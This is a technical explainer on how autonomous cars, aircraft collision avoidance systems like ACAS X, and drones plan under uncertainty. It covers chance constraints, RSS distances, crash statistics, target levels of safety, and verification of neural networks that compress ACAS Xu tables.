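A planner needs a fallback for when it can't find a plan that satisfies its constraints. The planner in *RADIUS* (Liu, Adu and colleagues, 2023) ends every plan with braking to a stop and checks the risk of the whole plan, including the braking. If it can't find a new plan in time, the car carries out the braking from the previous one. The planner calculates in advance which areas the car could occupy during each manoeuvre. While the car is driving, it bounds the probability that an obstacle will be in one of those areas. This method requires the obstacle's position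 to have a smooth probability density, but the density doesn't have to be Gaussian.

In 10,000 simulated runs along a kilometre of busy three-lane motorway, with a 5% risk limit, RADIUS completed far more runs than three other planners.

| Planner | Completed | Crashed | Stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIUS | 80.3% | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| REFINE, which avoids everything within five standard deviations | 61.0% | 0% | 39.0% |
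| CCPBA, which bounds the risk for Gaussian positions only | 44.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| Cantelli MPC, which uses only the mean and variance | 25.6% | 74.4% | 0% |

Cantelli's inequality overestimated the collision probability by an average of 18 percentage points for Gaussian obstacles, compared with 0.7 for RADIUS. When the Cantelli planner found no plan, it kept its speed and went on searching, sometimes until it hit the vehicle in front, so its many crashes don't show that the bound was unsafe. A car that makes a "safe" stop in a motorway lane is still a hazard to others.

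In a separate test of left turns across oncoming traffic, RADIUS took less time but crashed more often with a looser limit. With a limit of 1%, it had no crashes in 1,000 runs and took 8.9 seconds on average. At 20%, it crashed in 1.3% of runs and took 6.1 seconds. At 50%, it crashed in 4.4% and took 5.9 seconds, so raising the limit from 20% to 50% more than tripled the crashes and saved 0.2 seconds.

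Liu and colleagues state that the risk of a collision in which the car is at fault stays within the limit "for all time". But their proof applies the limit to each plan separately, and those risks can add up over a trip.

Sometimes a planner fails because it simplifies the shapes of vehicles. In one simulation in *U-OBCA*, a car 4.8 m long and 1.96 m wide has to park in a space of 8.4 by 2.4 m while another vehicle passes. Three earlier planners that represent vehicles as ellipses found no plan. The smallest ellipse around this car is 2.77 m wide, and ellipses enlarge the obstacles in the same way. *U-OBCA* represents the vehicles as rectangles and finds a plan.

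With a 1% limit on collision probability, the car waits for the other vehicle to pass, and 97.1% of 1,000 simulated attempts were free of collisions. With a 10% limit, the car goes first, and 87.0% of attempts were collision-free. With a planner that used the same shapes but made no allowance for uncertainty, only 1.4% were. The collision rate under the 1% limit was 2.9%, higher than the limit itself, because the limit applies to each time step and each obstacle separately rather than to the whole attempt.

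In 100 random corridors, a simulated wheelchair using *U-OBCA* reached its goal 97% of the time, compared with 82% to 84% for four planners that use ellipses. It also took less time to get there, 11.9 seconds compared with 12.9 to 13.6. Each plan took 0.11 seconds to compute, which is somewhat longer than with ellipses but short enough to replan several times a second.

Another remedy is to get more information. In Chen and colleagues' system, the car can query a large vision-language model in the cloud when its detector's classification of an object is uncertain. A query takes time, so the car first estimates whether the answer would improve its plan. It samples possible positions for the uncertain objects, plans a trajectory for each sample, and calculates how much better these plans are on average than its current cautious one. It sends the query only if the expected improvement is large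 enough to justify it and the answer should arrive in time. The cloud model can suggest keeping or changing lane, but the onboard planner still checks for collisions.

One simulated crossroads contained a doghouse and a moving Cybertruck, neither of which the car's detector recognised. Without a cloud model, the car always failed because it treated both objects so cautiously that no path remained. When it queried a cloud model at fixed intervals, it followed the truck and finished in 23.4 seconds. When it decided whether to query by estimating the value of doing so, it finished in 17.3 seconds, because it queried again while behind the truck and then overtook. On another route with two unrecognised objects, this last method succeeded in nearly all of 30 runs, at least six percentage points more often than the alternatives. With one unrecognised object or none, querying at fixed intervals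 was slightly faster.

This method identifies uncertainty that delays the car, which may differ from the uncertainty that makes it dangerous. If the detector misidentifies an object with high confidence, the error will not trigger a question. In tests on object types absent from its training data, the detector flagged only 61% as uncertain.

### Keeping a way out

A human driver on the slip road would carry on for a moment before deciding, watching the other car and keeping enough room to stop. *Contingency planning* lets an autonomous car do the same. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan as a shared trunk followed by a separate branch for each plausible future. The trunk has to suit every branch, because the car follows it while it is still unclear which future will occur.

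Suppose 60 m of slip road remain and the car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph). If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 28 m to stop, so it can keep its speed for another 2.1 seconds and still be able to stop before the road ends. If the other driver makes room in that time, the car merges ahead; otherwise it brakes. A planner that needed a single trajectory to be safe whether or not the other driver makes room would have to give up on merging ahead immediately.

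The planner has to choose when the branches separate. With more comfortable braking, at 2.5 m/s², the car can wait only one second. If the other driver's intention takes two seconds to become clear, the car must either brake harder or start slowing down before then. Many planners fix the branching time in advance. Zheng and colleagues warn that this can make the car too cautious or too slow to react, and describe newer methods that calculate it during the drive.

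A plan that is safe for the five seconds it covers may still lead to an unavoidable crash in the sixth. Planners can prevent this by requiring every branch to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as stopped in a safe place. Some learned planners lack this guarantee. CoPlanner, for example, uses a generative model to produce a shared first segment and several continuations, but doesn't ensure that a safe continuation will always exist.

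The alternative is to react after the hazard appears. This takes less computation, and Zheng and colleagues find it is the usual approach to internal faults such as a failed sensor. It works only if the car can still avoid a collision at that point. At 20 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 5.7 m to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a child steps out from behind the van 4 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time. A contingency planner includes a branch in which the child appears, and slows the car beforehand so that this branch remains safe. At 10 mph, the car can stop in 1.4 m with the same braking.

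Contingency planning protects only against the futures included in its tree. If the tree has one branch for a driver who brakes and another for one who holds speed, the plan offers no protection against a driver who accelerates to close the gap. Adding futures quickly increases the computation required. Three drivers with two choices each give eight combinations, and a second round of choices raises the number to 64. A planner can weight the branches by probability and drop those whose combined probability is within a risk limit, but then it again depends on the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

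### Fixed distances instead of probabilities

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, avoids predicting probabilities for other drivers' behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It sets rules for reasonable driving, and proves that if every road user follows them, there will be no collisions. The best-known rule sets the minimum distance d between a car and the one in front:

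d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to B, while the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

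For two cars travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 29 m. Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where the car's view is blocked.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected purely statistical guarantees because they require too much driving. They put the human fatality rate at about one per million hours and argued that society would expect autonomous cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a fatality. Engineers would have to repeat the driving after each software change. Simulation doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to show that the simulated drivers respond as real ones would.

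But the values in the formula also reflect a choice about risk. If the engineer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the minimum distance falls from 29 m to 21 m. If the front car might hit something and stop dead, the distance rises to 54 m. Choosing 8 m/s² means accepting some collisions when the front car brakes harder than that. If this happens in one emergency stop in a thousand, the rule has a failure probability, even though the formula doesn't include one. The 2017 paper also treats sensor errors statistically, so the guarantee depends on the car measuring distances and speeds correctly.

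RSS makes the choice easier to examine. Engineers can use ordinary recordings to measure how hard cars brake, and a regulator can argue for a braking rate of 8 m/s² rather than 6. A collision probability of one in a billion is much harder to measure.

Fixed distances can make a car overcautious too. When the car merges, it becomes the front car for the driver behind. If that driver takes one second to respond and the other values stay the same, the rule requires 44 m behind the car as well as 29 m in front. Including its own length, the car would need a gap of almost 80 m, which is rare in busy traffic at 45 mph.

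### What operators disclose

RSS sets rules to keep a car from being at fault in a crash, but a car that follows them can still be in a crash that someone else causes. Waymo's crash statistics include crashes regardless of who was at fault. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

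The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

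The table adds approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the crash counts implied by the published figures. The calculation treats crashes as independent and the human crash rate as exact.

| Source of the comparison | Outcome | Crashes implied | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
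| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Police-reportable crash | 64 | 68% | 60–76% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large, and the choice of human benchmark is a bigger source of doubt. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo bases its benchmark on police reports and applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% to 77%, depending on how Waymo applies the correction. Clubic adds that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone.

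Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the reduction in accidents may come from automatic emergency braking rather than better driving decisions. Comparing Waymo's cars with attentive people driving new cars would measure something different, and would probably show a smaller reduction.

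The average also hides differences between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the IIHS found the largest reductions in Phoenix (76%) and Los Angeles (71%), but a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers.

Crash counts also depend on how a crash is defined. Federal rules require Waymo to report any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, and Infobae counts 797 such reports in six months. The IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. They could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because it voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, which other companies don't have to do.

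These figures measure the combined result of Waymo's sensors, predictions, planner and choice of where to operate, so they do not show how the planner handles risk. A planner that caps the collision probability and one that penalises it could produce the same crash rate. Mobileye promotes RSS. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, has published the outline of its safety case, a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe. None of the three companies appears to have said in any public document whether its deployed planner uses a chance constraint, or with what limit.

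The risk limits in research papers would be far too loose for public roads. RADIUS crashed in 0.8% of its one-kilometre runs, or about 13,000 crashes per million miles. That is roughly 10,000 times Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes, although the simulated traffic was deliberately difficult.

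## Planning under uncertainty in aviation

Aviation's limits on collision risk are public, whereas carmakers rarely publish the collision risk their planners accept. Airspace designers use these limits to decide how far apart aircraft must fly, before anyone plans a particular flight. The ACAS X collision avoidance system uses penalties instead of a risk limit, so engineers have to run simulations to find out how safe it is.

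### From an accident rate to a distance

A *target level of safety* is the accident rate that an aviation operation must not exceed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) states it per flight hour. ICAO's *BOBASMA Horizontal Safety Monitoring Report*, which covers the airspace over the Bay of Bengal, the Arabian Sea and the Indian Ocean, gives a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours. According to *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, this target applies separately to loss of spacing sideways, along the route and vertically, so the total could reach one accident in 67 million hours. For the vertical dimension, ICAO also has a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for technical risk, which comes from errors in measuring and holding altitude, not from human errors such as flying at the wrong level.

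Analysts use a *collision-risk model* to check whether an airspace meets these targets, because counting accidents would take too long. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence that the rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would require 600 million flight hours without an accident. The model instead multiplies quantities that are easier to estimate. Suppose each aircraft passes directly above or below another, assigned to a level 1,000 feet away, once every ten flight hours, and the two are actually at the same height in 2 out of 100 million such passes. The vertical risk is then 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just within the technical target.

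Traffic recordings show how often aircraft pass each other. The probability that they are at the same height is much harder to estimate, because it depends on height errors too rare to count. Analysts therefore fit a curve to the ordinary errors and extend it to the large ones. Suppose two aircraft are assigned heights 1,000 feet apart, the error in their height difference has a standard deviation of 150 feet, and they collide if their heights are within 50 feet. A bell curve gives a collision probability of about 1 in 8 billion per pass. A double exponential curve, which has the same standard deviation but makes large errors more common, gives about 1 in 25,000. With one pass every ten hours, the estimated risk is far below the technical target using the bell curve, but more than a thousand times above it using the double exponential.

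Regulators use collision risk models before changing the rules. *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM* (2005), from the Dutch national aerospace laboratory NLR, assesses the vertical collision risk over Africa and the Indian Ocean ahead of a planned reduction in vertical separation.

Navigation standards limit how far an aircraft may stray from its route. Under the RNP 1 standard, an aircraft must stay within 1 nautical mile (1.85 km) of its intended path for at least 95% of the flight. The probability of straying more than 2 nautical miles without a warning to the crew must not exceed 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. If the error follows a bell curve and only just meets the 95% requirement, the aircraft spends an average of about a third of a second per hour more than 2 nautical miles from its path. If each excursion lasts 30 seconds, one occurs every 94 hours on average, and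 the equipment must warn the crew of all but about one in a thousand to meet the second requirement.

These calculations lead to fixed distances. In cruise, aircraft must usually be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. This resembles constraint tightening, except that specialists choose the margin once for a whole airspace. Controllers and planning software then only have to keep the distance.

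### How ACAS X weighs its advice

ACAS X is a backup for when separation has already failed. Most of its computation takes place years before a flight, when engineers build the table that it uses to choose its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system based on an early version for airliners, which they built to study neural networks as replacements for the table. VerticalCAS describes an encounter with five variables:

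- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft;
- the vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft;
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft;
- τ, the number of seconds until the two are too close horizontally;
- the previous advice.

Dividing each variable into steps gives about 36 million states. In each state, the system can issue one of eight advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or tell the pilot that there is no conflict. The probabilistic model gives each aircraft three possible accelerations in the next second, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. This makes nine possible outcomes for each combination of state and advice. The program then computes a score Q for each combination:

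Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The first term, R, is the immediate reward, which is negative for near mid-air collisions, alerts and reversals of earlier advice. The second is the average score one second later, assuming the best advice from then on. Since τ falls by one every second, dynamic programming can fill in the table by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. This took Julian and Kochenderfer's program a few minutes.

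Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near mid-air collision and 10 for an alert. Ignoring other penalties, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the probability is 30% and no advice would change it, staying silent scores best. The calculation contains no risk limit Δ, so ACAS X doesn't solve a chance-constrained problem. Engineers control its safety only indirectly, by adjusting the penalties.

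During the flight, ACAS X averages the scores over the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of both aircraft. Suppose another aircraft is descending towards the pilot's own, with a 60% probability of levelling off and a 40% probability of continuing to descend. If it levels off, the penalty is 1 point for giving no advice and 10 for advising the pilot to descend. If it keeps descending, the penalties are 50 and 15. The average penalty is 20.6 for no advice and 12 for the advice to descend, so ACAS X issues that advice, even though the other aircraft is more likely to level off. When the state falls between grid points, the system interpolates between them, as *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes.

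Averaging the scores this way treats all uncertainty as if it will disappear after the next second, so the system never recommends a manoeuvre just to get a better view. A car approaching a parked van often needs such a manoeuvre, but an aircraft has less need for one because its sensors can usually track the other aircraft whichever way it turns.

### Risk ratios and alert rates

Engineers test the finished collision avoidance system on simulated encounters and count near mid-air collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives the standard definition of a near mid-air collision as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these events are thought to be actual collisions. Counting near mid-air collisions lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape.

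The *risk ratio* compares the probability of a near mid-air collision with and without the system. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) computes it as

risk ratio = Σ wᵢ P(NMAC with system)ᵢ / Σ wᵢ P(NMAC without system)ᵢ

Here NMAC stands for near mid-air collision, and wᵢ is the weight of encounter i in an *encounter model*, a statistical description, based on recorded traffic, of how aircraft fly when they come close to each other. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has built a *correlated* model for encounters in which air traffic control usually influences both aircraft, and *uncorrelated* models for aircraft that fly independently until they meet.

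Engineers also measure how often a system alerts, because a safe system could still be useless if it alerted constantly. They often do this on a separate set of ordinary encounters. The speed-change paper measured safety with the Lincoln Laboratory correlated model and alerts with a set called OpSuit. Advice that only changed an aircraft's speed had a risk ratio 6 to 69 times higher than that of vertical or horizontal advice, and produced three to four times as many alerts. Vertical advice has an advantage because 100 feet of vertical separation is enough to avoid a near mid-air collision. An aircraft in level flight gains that 100 feet about 5.5 seconds after the pilot starts responding to VerticalCAS's climb advisory, even at the advisory's lowest acceleration.

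*Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxi traffic, uses a risk ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X with vertical and speed advice. The ratio comes from simulations in which the probability of a near mid-air collision fell from 0.301% to 0.0015% per encounter. ACAS X has a smaller advantage over TCAS, with a 20% lower risk of collision and 65% fewer nuisance alerts, according to The Air Current. On TRAMS, a set of encounters from recorded traffic, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports 52% fewer total alerts for ACAS X than for TCAS (121,267 compared with 252,656).

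A risk ratio depends heavily on the mix of encounters. Suppose the system has a ratio of 0.002 when the other aircraft flies steadily and 0.3 when it turns or climbs at the last moment. If late manoeuvres account for 1% of the original risk, the overall ratio is 0.005. If they account for 20%, it is 0.062, about 12 times as high.

The pilots' behaviour matters even more. If the simulated pilots always follow the advice but real pilots ignore it in one encounter out of five, the ratio rises from 0.005 to about 0.2. This is one reason nuisance alerts are a safety problem. The Air Current reports that compliance with TCAS advice is lower than it could be, and that pilots respond more readily when they get fewer false alarms.

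A risk ratio also doesn't measure how often encounters happen. With a 0.0015% chance of a near mid-air collision per encounter, and a collision in at most a tenth of those, the collision probability is at most 1.5 in a million per encounter. An aircraft could have one such encounter every 300 flight hours and stay within 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But ICAO sets separation distances without counting on collision avoidance. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), likewise describes TCAS as a supplement to the pilot, who remains responsible for avoiding collisions.

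### Planning around wind and storms

Air traffic controllers try to resolve conflicts much earlier, typically up to 30 minutes ahead. Over 20 minutes, a 5% error in the speed of an aircraft flying at 450 knots shifts its position by 7.5 nautical miles, which is more than the minimum separation.

One remedy is to calculate the probability of a conflict. Suppose two aircraft are predicted to pass 10 nautical miles apart, and the error in that distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 nautical miles. The probability of their coming within 5 nautical miles of each other is about 5%. To reduce this to 1%, a controller would have to plan for a separation of 12 nautical miles. If waiting ten minutes halves the error, 8.5 nautical miles is enough. Waiting therefore avoids some unnecessary turns, but any turn that is still needed has to be sharper.

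Much of the error comes from wind, which affects nearby aircraft in similar ways. Suppose two aircraft are flying in the same direction, each with an error of 3 nautical miles along its route. If the errors are independent, the error in the distance between the aircraft is 4.2 nautical miles. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.9 nautical miles. Treating the errors as independent would make the planned separation much wider than necessary.

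In *Robust aircraft conflict resolution under trajectory prediction uncertainty*, Dias and Rey (2020) look for the smallest changes of speed and heading that keep all aircraft separated for every speed error within a chosen set. The final plan doesn't use probabilities. Allowing for errors of up to 5% hardly increased the changes needed. With larger errors, several test cases had no solution, mostly those with many conflicts between aircraft that were already close together. A chance constraint might still allow a plan in such cases by accepting a small probability of losing separation. Controllers could also send an aircraft to another altitude, which the model doesn't allow. Dias and Rey tested their method only on standard benchmark problems.

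Thunderstorms are harder to predict than wind because they grow, move and merge while an aircraft is approaching. Hentzen and colleagues (2018) built a statistical model of storm development from forecast data. Their planner uses it to choose the route with the highest probability of reaching the destination while avoiding the storms. It can find this route by dynamic programming. The score is 1 at the destination, 0 inside a storm, and elsewhere the average score that follows the best choice of heading. This score is the probability of success, so no one has to choose a penalty for hitting a storm.

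Maximising the probability of safety can lead to a different route than capping the risk. Suppose an aircraft can fly through a gap between two storms with an 8% risk that it closes, take a 12-minute detour with a 0.5% risk, or take a 40-minute detour with a 0.4% risk. A planner that maximises safety takes the 40-minute detour, while one that minimises delay with a 1% risk limit takes the 12-minute detour. Hentzen and colleagues tested their approach in simulation, using forecasts and observations of real storms.

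### Chance constraints for air taxis and drones

Air taxis and delivery drones would fly close to buildings and each other, often without a controller keeping them apart. *Probabilistic Guaranteed Path Planning for Safe Urban Air Mobility* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines a chance constraint with RRT\*, a version of the rapidly exploring random tree that keeps improving its path as it adds branches. The planner models each obstacle's position as a two-dimensional bell curve, draws an ellipse that contains the position with 95% probability, and rejects any branch that enters the ellipse.

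In the simulation, one aircraft flies past four obstacles. The ellipse around each obstacle extends 2 units from its centre in one direction and 1 unit in the other. With a 5% risk for each obstacle at each time step, Boole's inequality limits the total risk to 20% per step. After five steps, the bound for the whole flight reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

The actual collision risk could be far lower than the planner's 5%. The ellipse leaves out 5% of the obstacle's possible positions, but these are spread all around the ellipse, and only a few are close enough to the aircraft for a collision. If a collision means coming within 0.1 units of the obstacle's position, an aircraft at the edge of the ellipse has a collision probability of less than 0.1%. The 5% therefore sets the size of the ellipse but is a poor estimate of the collision risk. Wu and colleagues left planning for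 several aircraft at once to later work.

*SwarmCCO* (Arul and Manocha, 2020) presents a planning method for many small drones, each of which chooses its own velocity. A chance constraint for each neighbour rules out velocities that are too likely to lead to a collision. The first version assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and the second fits a combination of several bell curves. With four drones, the first took about 5 milliseconds per drone to find a path and the second about 9. Both had fewer collisions than a planner with no chance constraints. The second also gave shorter paths and could find a way through tight spaces where the first might leave no acceptable velocity. These results also come only from simulation.

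### Standards for ACAS X and uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to look out for others, so it needs a *detect-and-avoid* system. The system should first keep the aircraft "well clear" of others, so that no one has to make an emergency manoeuvre. In the main US standard, this means staying roughly 4,000 feet away horizontally or 450 feet vertically, with the horizontal distance increasing when the aircraft are closing fast. If that fails, the system has to prevent a collision. GlobalSpec describes ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger uncrewed aircraft, as doing both.

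The FAA's latest equipment standard for detect-and-avoid systems, TSO-C211a, took effect on February 26, 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* quotes the manufacturer Reliable Robotics as saying that the new standards add equipment for flights near airports, radar that supports ACAS Xu, and requirements for busy urban airspace below 5,000 feet. Such standards set minimum performance for equipment but don't authorize anyone to fly.

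FAA (2025) expected to publish its guidance on approving detect-and-avoid systems in June 2027, but FAA (2026) now expects to publish it in June 2028. DO-365D, the next version of the underlying standard, was also unfinished in June 2026. In Europe, the standard described in sUAS News' *ED-271A* (2024) covers certified, remotely piloted aircraft flying under instrument flight rules in airspace classes A to G.

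The other versions of ACAS X are at different stages:

| Version | Intended aircraft | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xa | Airliners and other large crewed aircraft | Standard complete; FAA guidance on installation due April 2027 |
| Xu | Larger uncrewed aircraft | Standard complete since 2020; FAA guidance due June 2028 |
| sXu | Small drones | Not on the FAA's June 2026 list of pending work |
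| Xr | Helicopters | Standard still in draft |

A system can have a complete standard and still not be installed on aircraft. Maggard said in September 2023 that US rules already accepted ACAS Xa in place of TCAS, but that no manufacturer had applied for certification under the standard then in force. European rules didn't yet allow it. For ACAS Xr, FAA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes three successful flight test events, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on the draft European standard until May 4.

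### The problem of low altitude

Probabilities are easier to estimate in high-altitude airspace than on a road. VerticalCAS describes an encounter with five numbers, while planning software for a car merging into traffic has to account for the position, speed and intentions of every driver nearby. Airliners follow flight plans, their transponders report their altitude, and their pilots train to follow collision avoidance advice immediately. Decades of recorded traffic also show how airliners behave when they come close to each other.

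These advantages weaken near the ground, where helicopters, light aircraft and drones change direction more often and some carry no transponder. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet collided over Brazil after the Embraer's transponder stopped working without its pilots noticing, so neither crew got a warning. Recordings based on transponders also miss such aircraft, and no recordings can show how future air taxis will fly. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) examines whether the existing encounter models apply at low altitude.

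On January 29, 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The airliner's TCAS warned the crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but didn't tell them how to avoid it. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that TCAS worked as designed. It gives no avoidance advice below 900 feet when the aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing, to limit nuisance alerts near airports.

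ACAS Xa has the same cut-offs, so its table doesn't change the advice pilots get below them. When investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the traffic warning came 8 seconds earlier. Lowering the cut-off to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr, and leaving the airliner's TCAS unchanged, reduced it by more than 50%. These figures apply to the circumstances of one accident, and an average over all low-altitude encounters could be quite different. The simulations also don't show how many extra nuisance alerts a lower cut-off would cause.

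In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, NASA researchers Rorie and Sadler (2026) took 12 airline and business jet pilots through 11 scenarios and asked them about a lower cut-off. All 12 favoured changing the cut-off, and seven suggested 500 feet for landing aircraft. The pilots also warned that extra false alarms could damage trust in the system and distract them from landing. Rorie and Sadler note that every scenario involved a genuine threat, so the study couldn't test how pilots would react to false alarms. The pilots also knew that the study was a response to the Washington accident.

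A US House bill, the ALERT Act, would require the FAA to evaluate whether lower cut-offs are feasible, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section*. The NTSB objects that this falls short of its recommendations, which include fitting ACAS X to all aircraft that must now carry TCAS if the evaluation finds that lower cut-offs are safe. In November 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed to require civilian aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the rules for military aircraft were still under negotiation. The Washington helicopter was not broadcasting its position, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, so ADS-B In alone would not have received the position directly from the helicopter.

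## Neural networks that replace tables and simulation codes on board aircraft

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. The table for its turns is too large for many certified aircraft computers, so engineers have trained small neural networks to imitate it. Engineers have also trained networks to replace slow physics calculations, and they can sometimes ensure that any errors those networks make are on the safe side.

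### Compressing the table

For each of 120 million states, the turn table scores five advisories: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dynamic programming first produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Reducing the number of states by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 GB, while older avionics require less than about 120 MB. Newer computers could hold 2 GB, but certifying them is slow and expensive.

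Julian and colleagues' network takes up 2.4 MB. The best and second-best advisories often have similar scores, so a network can predict the scores accurately and still rank them in the wrong order. A network trained to minimise ordinary squared error matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then added a heavier penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating another's, and the match rose to 90–94%. Over all states, the network disagreed with the table 2% of the time.

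The network also took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 smaller networks, each covering one part of the table. Only one runs for any given state, which makes the set slightly faster than the table.

### Why a close match is not enough

Two per cent of 120 million states is 2.4 million, and the average doesn't show which states these are. Suppose the table gives no alert in 90% of states. A network that matches the table in all of these states but in only 60% of the others matches it in 96% of states overall, yet differs from it in 40% of the states where the table advises a turn.

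*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in five widely used ACAS Xu networks. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of no-alert states but in only 57–70% of the states that call for a turn. These tables have about 450 million states, compared with 120 million in the 2018 paper, so some of the mismatch may come from a different version of the table.

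A mismatch between the networks and the table isn't always dangerous. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision that the table did not. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0147% with the table and 0.0185% with the first set of small networks. Julian and colleagues then removed a sudden jump in the scores that the networks couldn't reproduce, and trained them on the advice that ACAS Xu gives after its in-flight adjustments. These changes lowered the networks' probability to 0.0145%.

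If every encounter has equal weight, those percentages represent 1,472 near mid-air collisions for the table, 1,846 for the first networks and 1,451 for the final ones. The first networks were clearly worse than the table. The final networks had 21 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, but this difference could easily be due to chance unless both failed in almost exactly the same encounters. The final networks also reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table.

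### Bounding the network's advice

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that checks a network over whole ranges of states, whereas simulations test only a finite number. The engineer specifies a range of inputs and an unwanted output, and the tool searches the range for an input that produces that output. If none exists, the network is free of that fault throughout the range, including between the table's grid points.

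The ACAS Xu networks are built from *rectified linear units*, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check. Reluplex starts with a solution that may break the rectified linear rule at some units and repairs those units one at a time. It considers a unit's two cases, zero or positive, separately only when repeated repairs fail.

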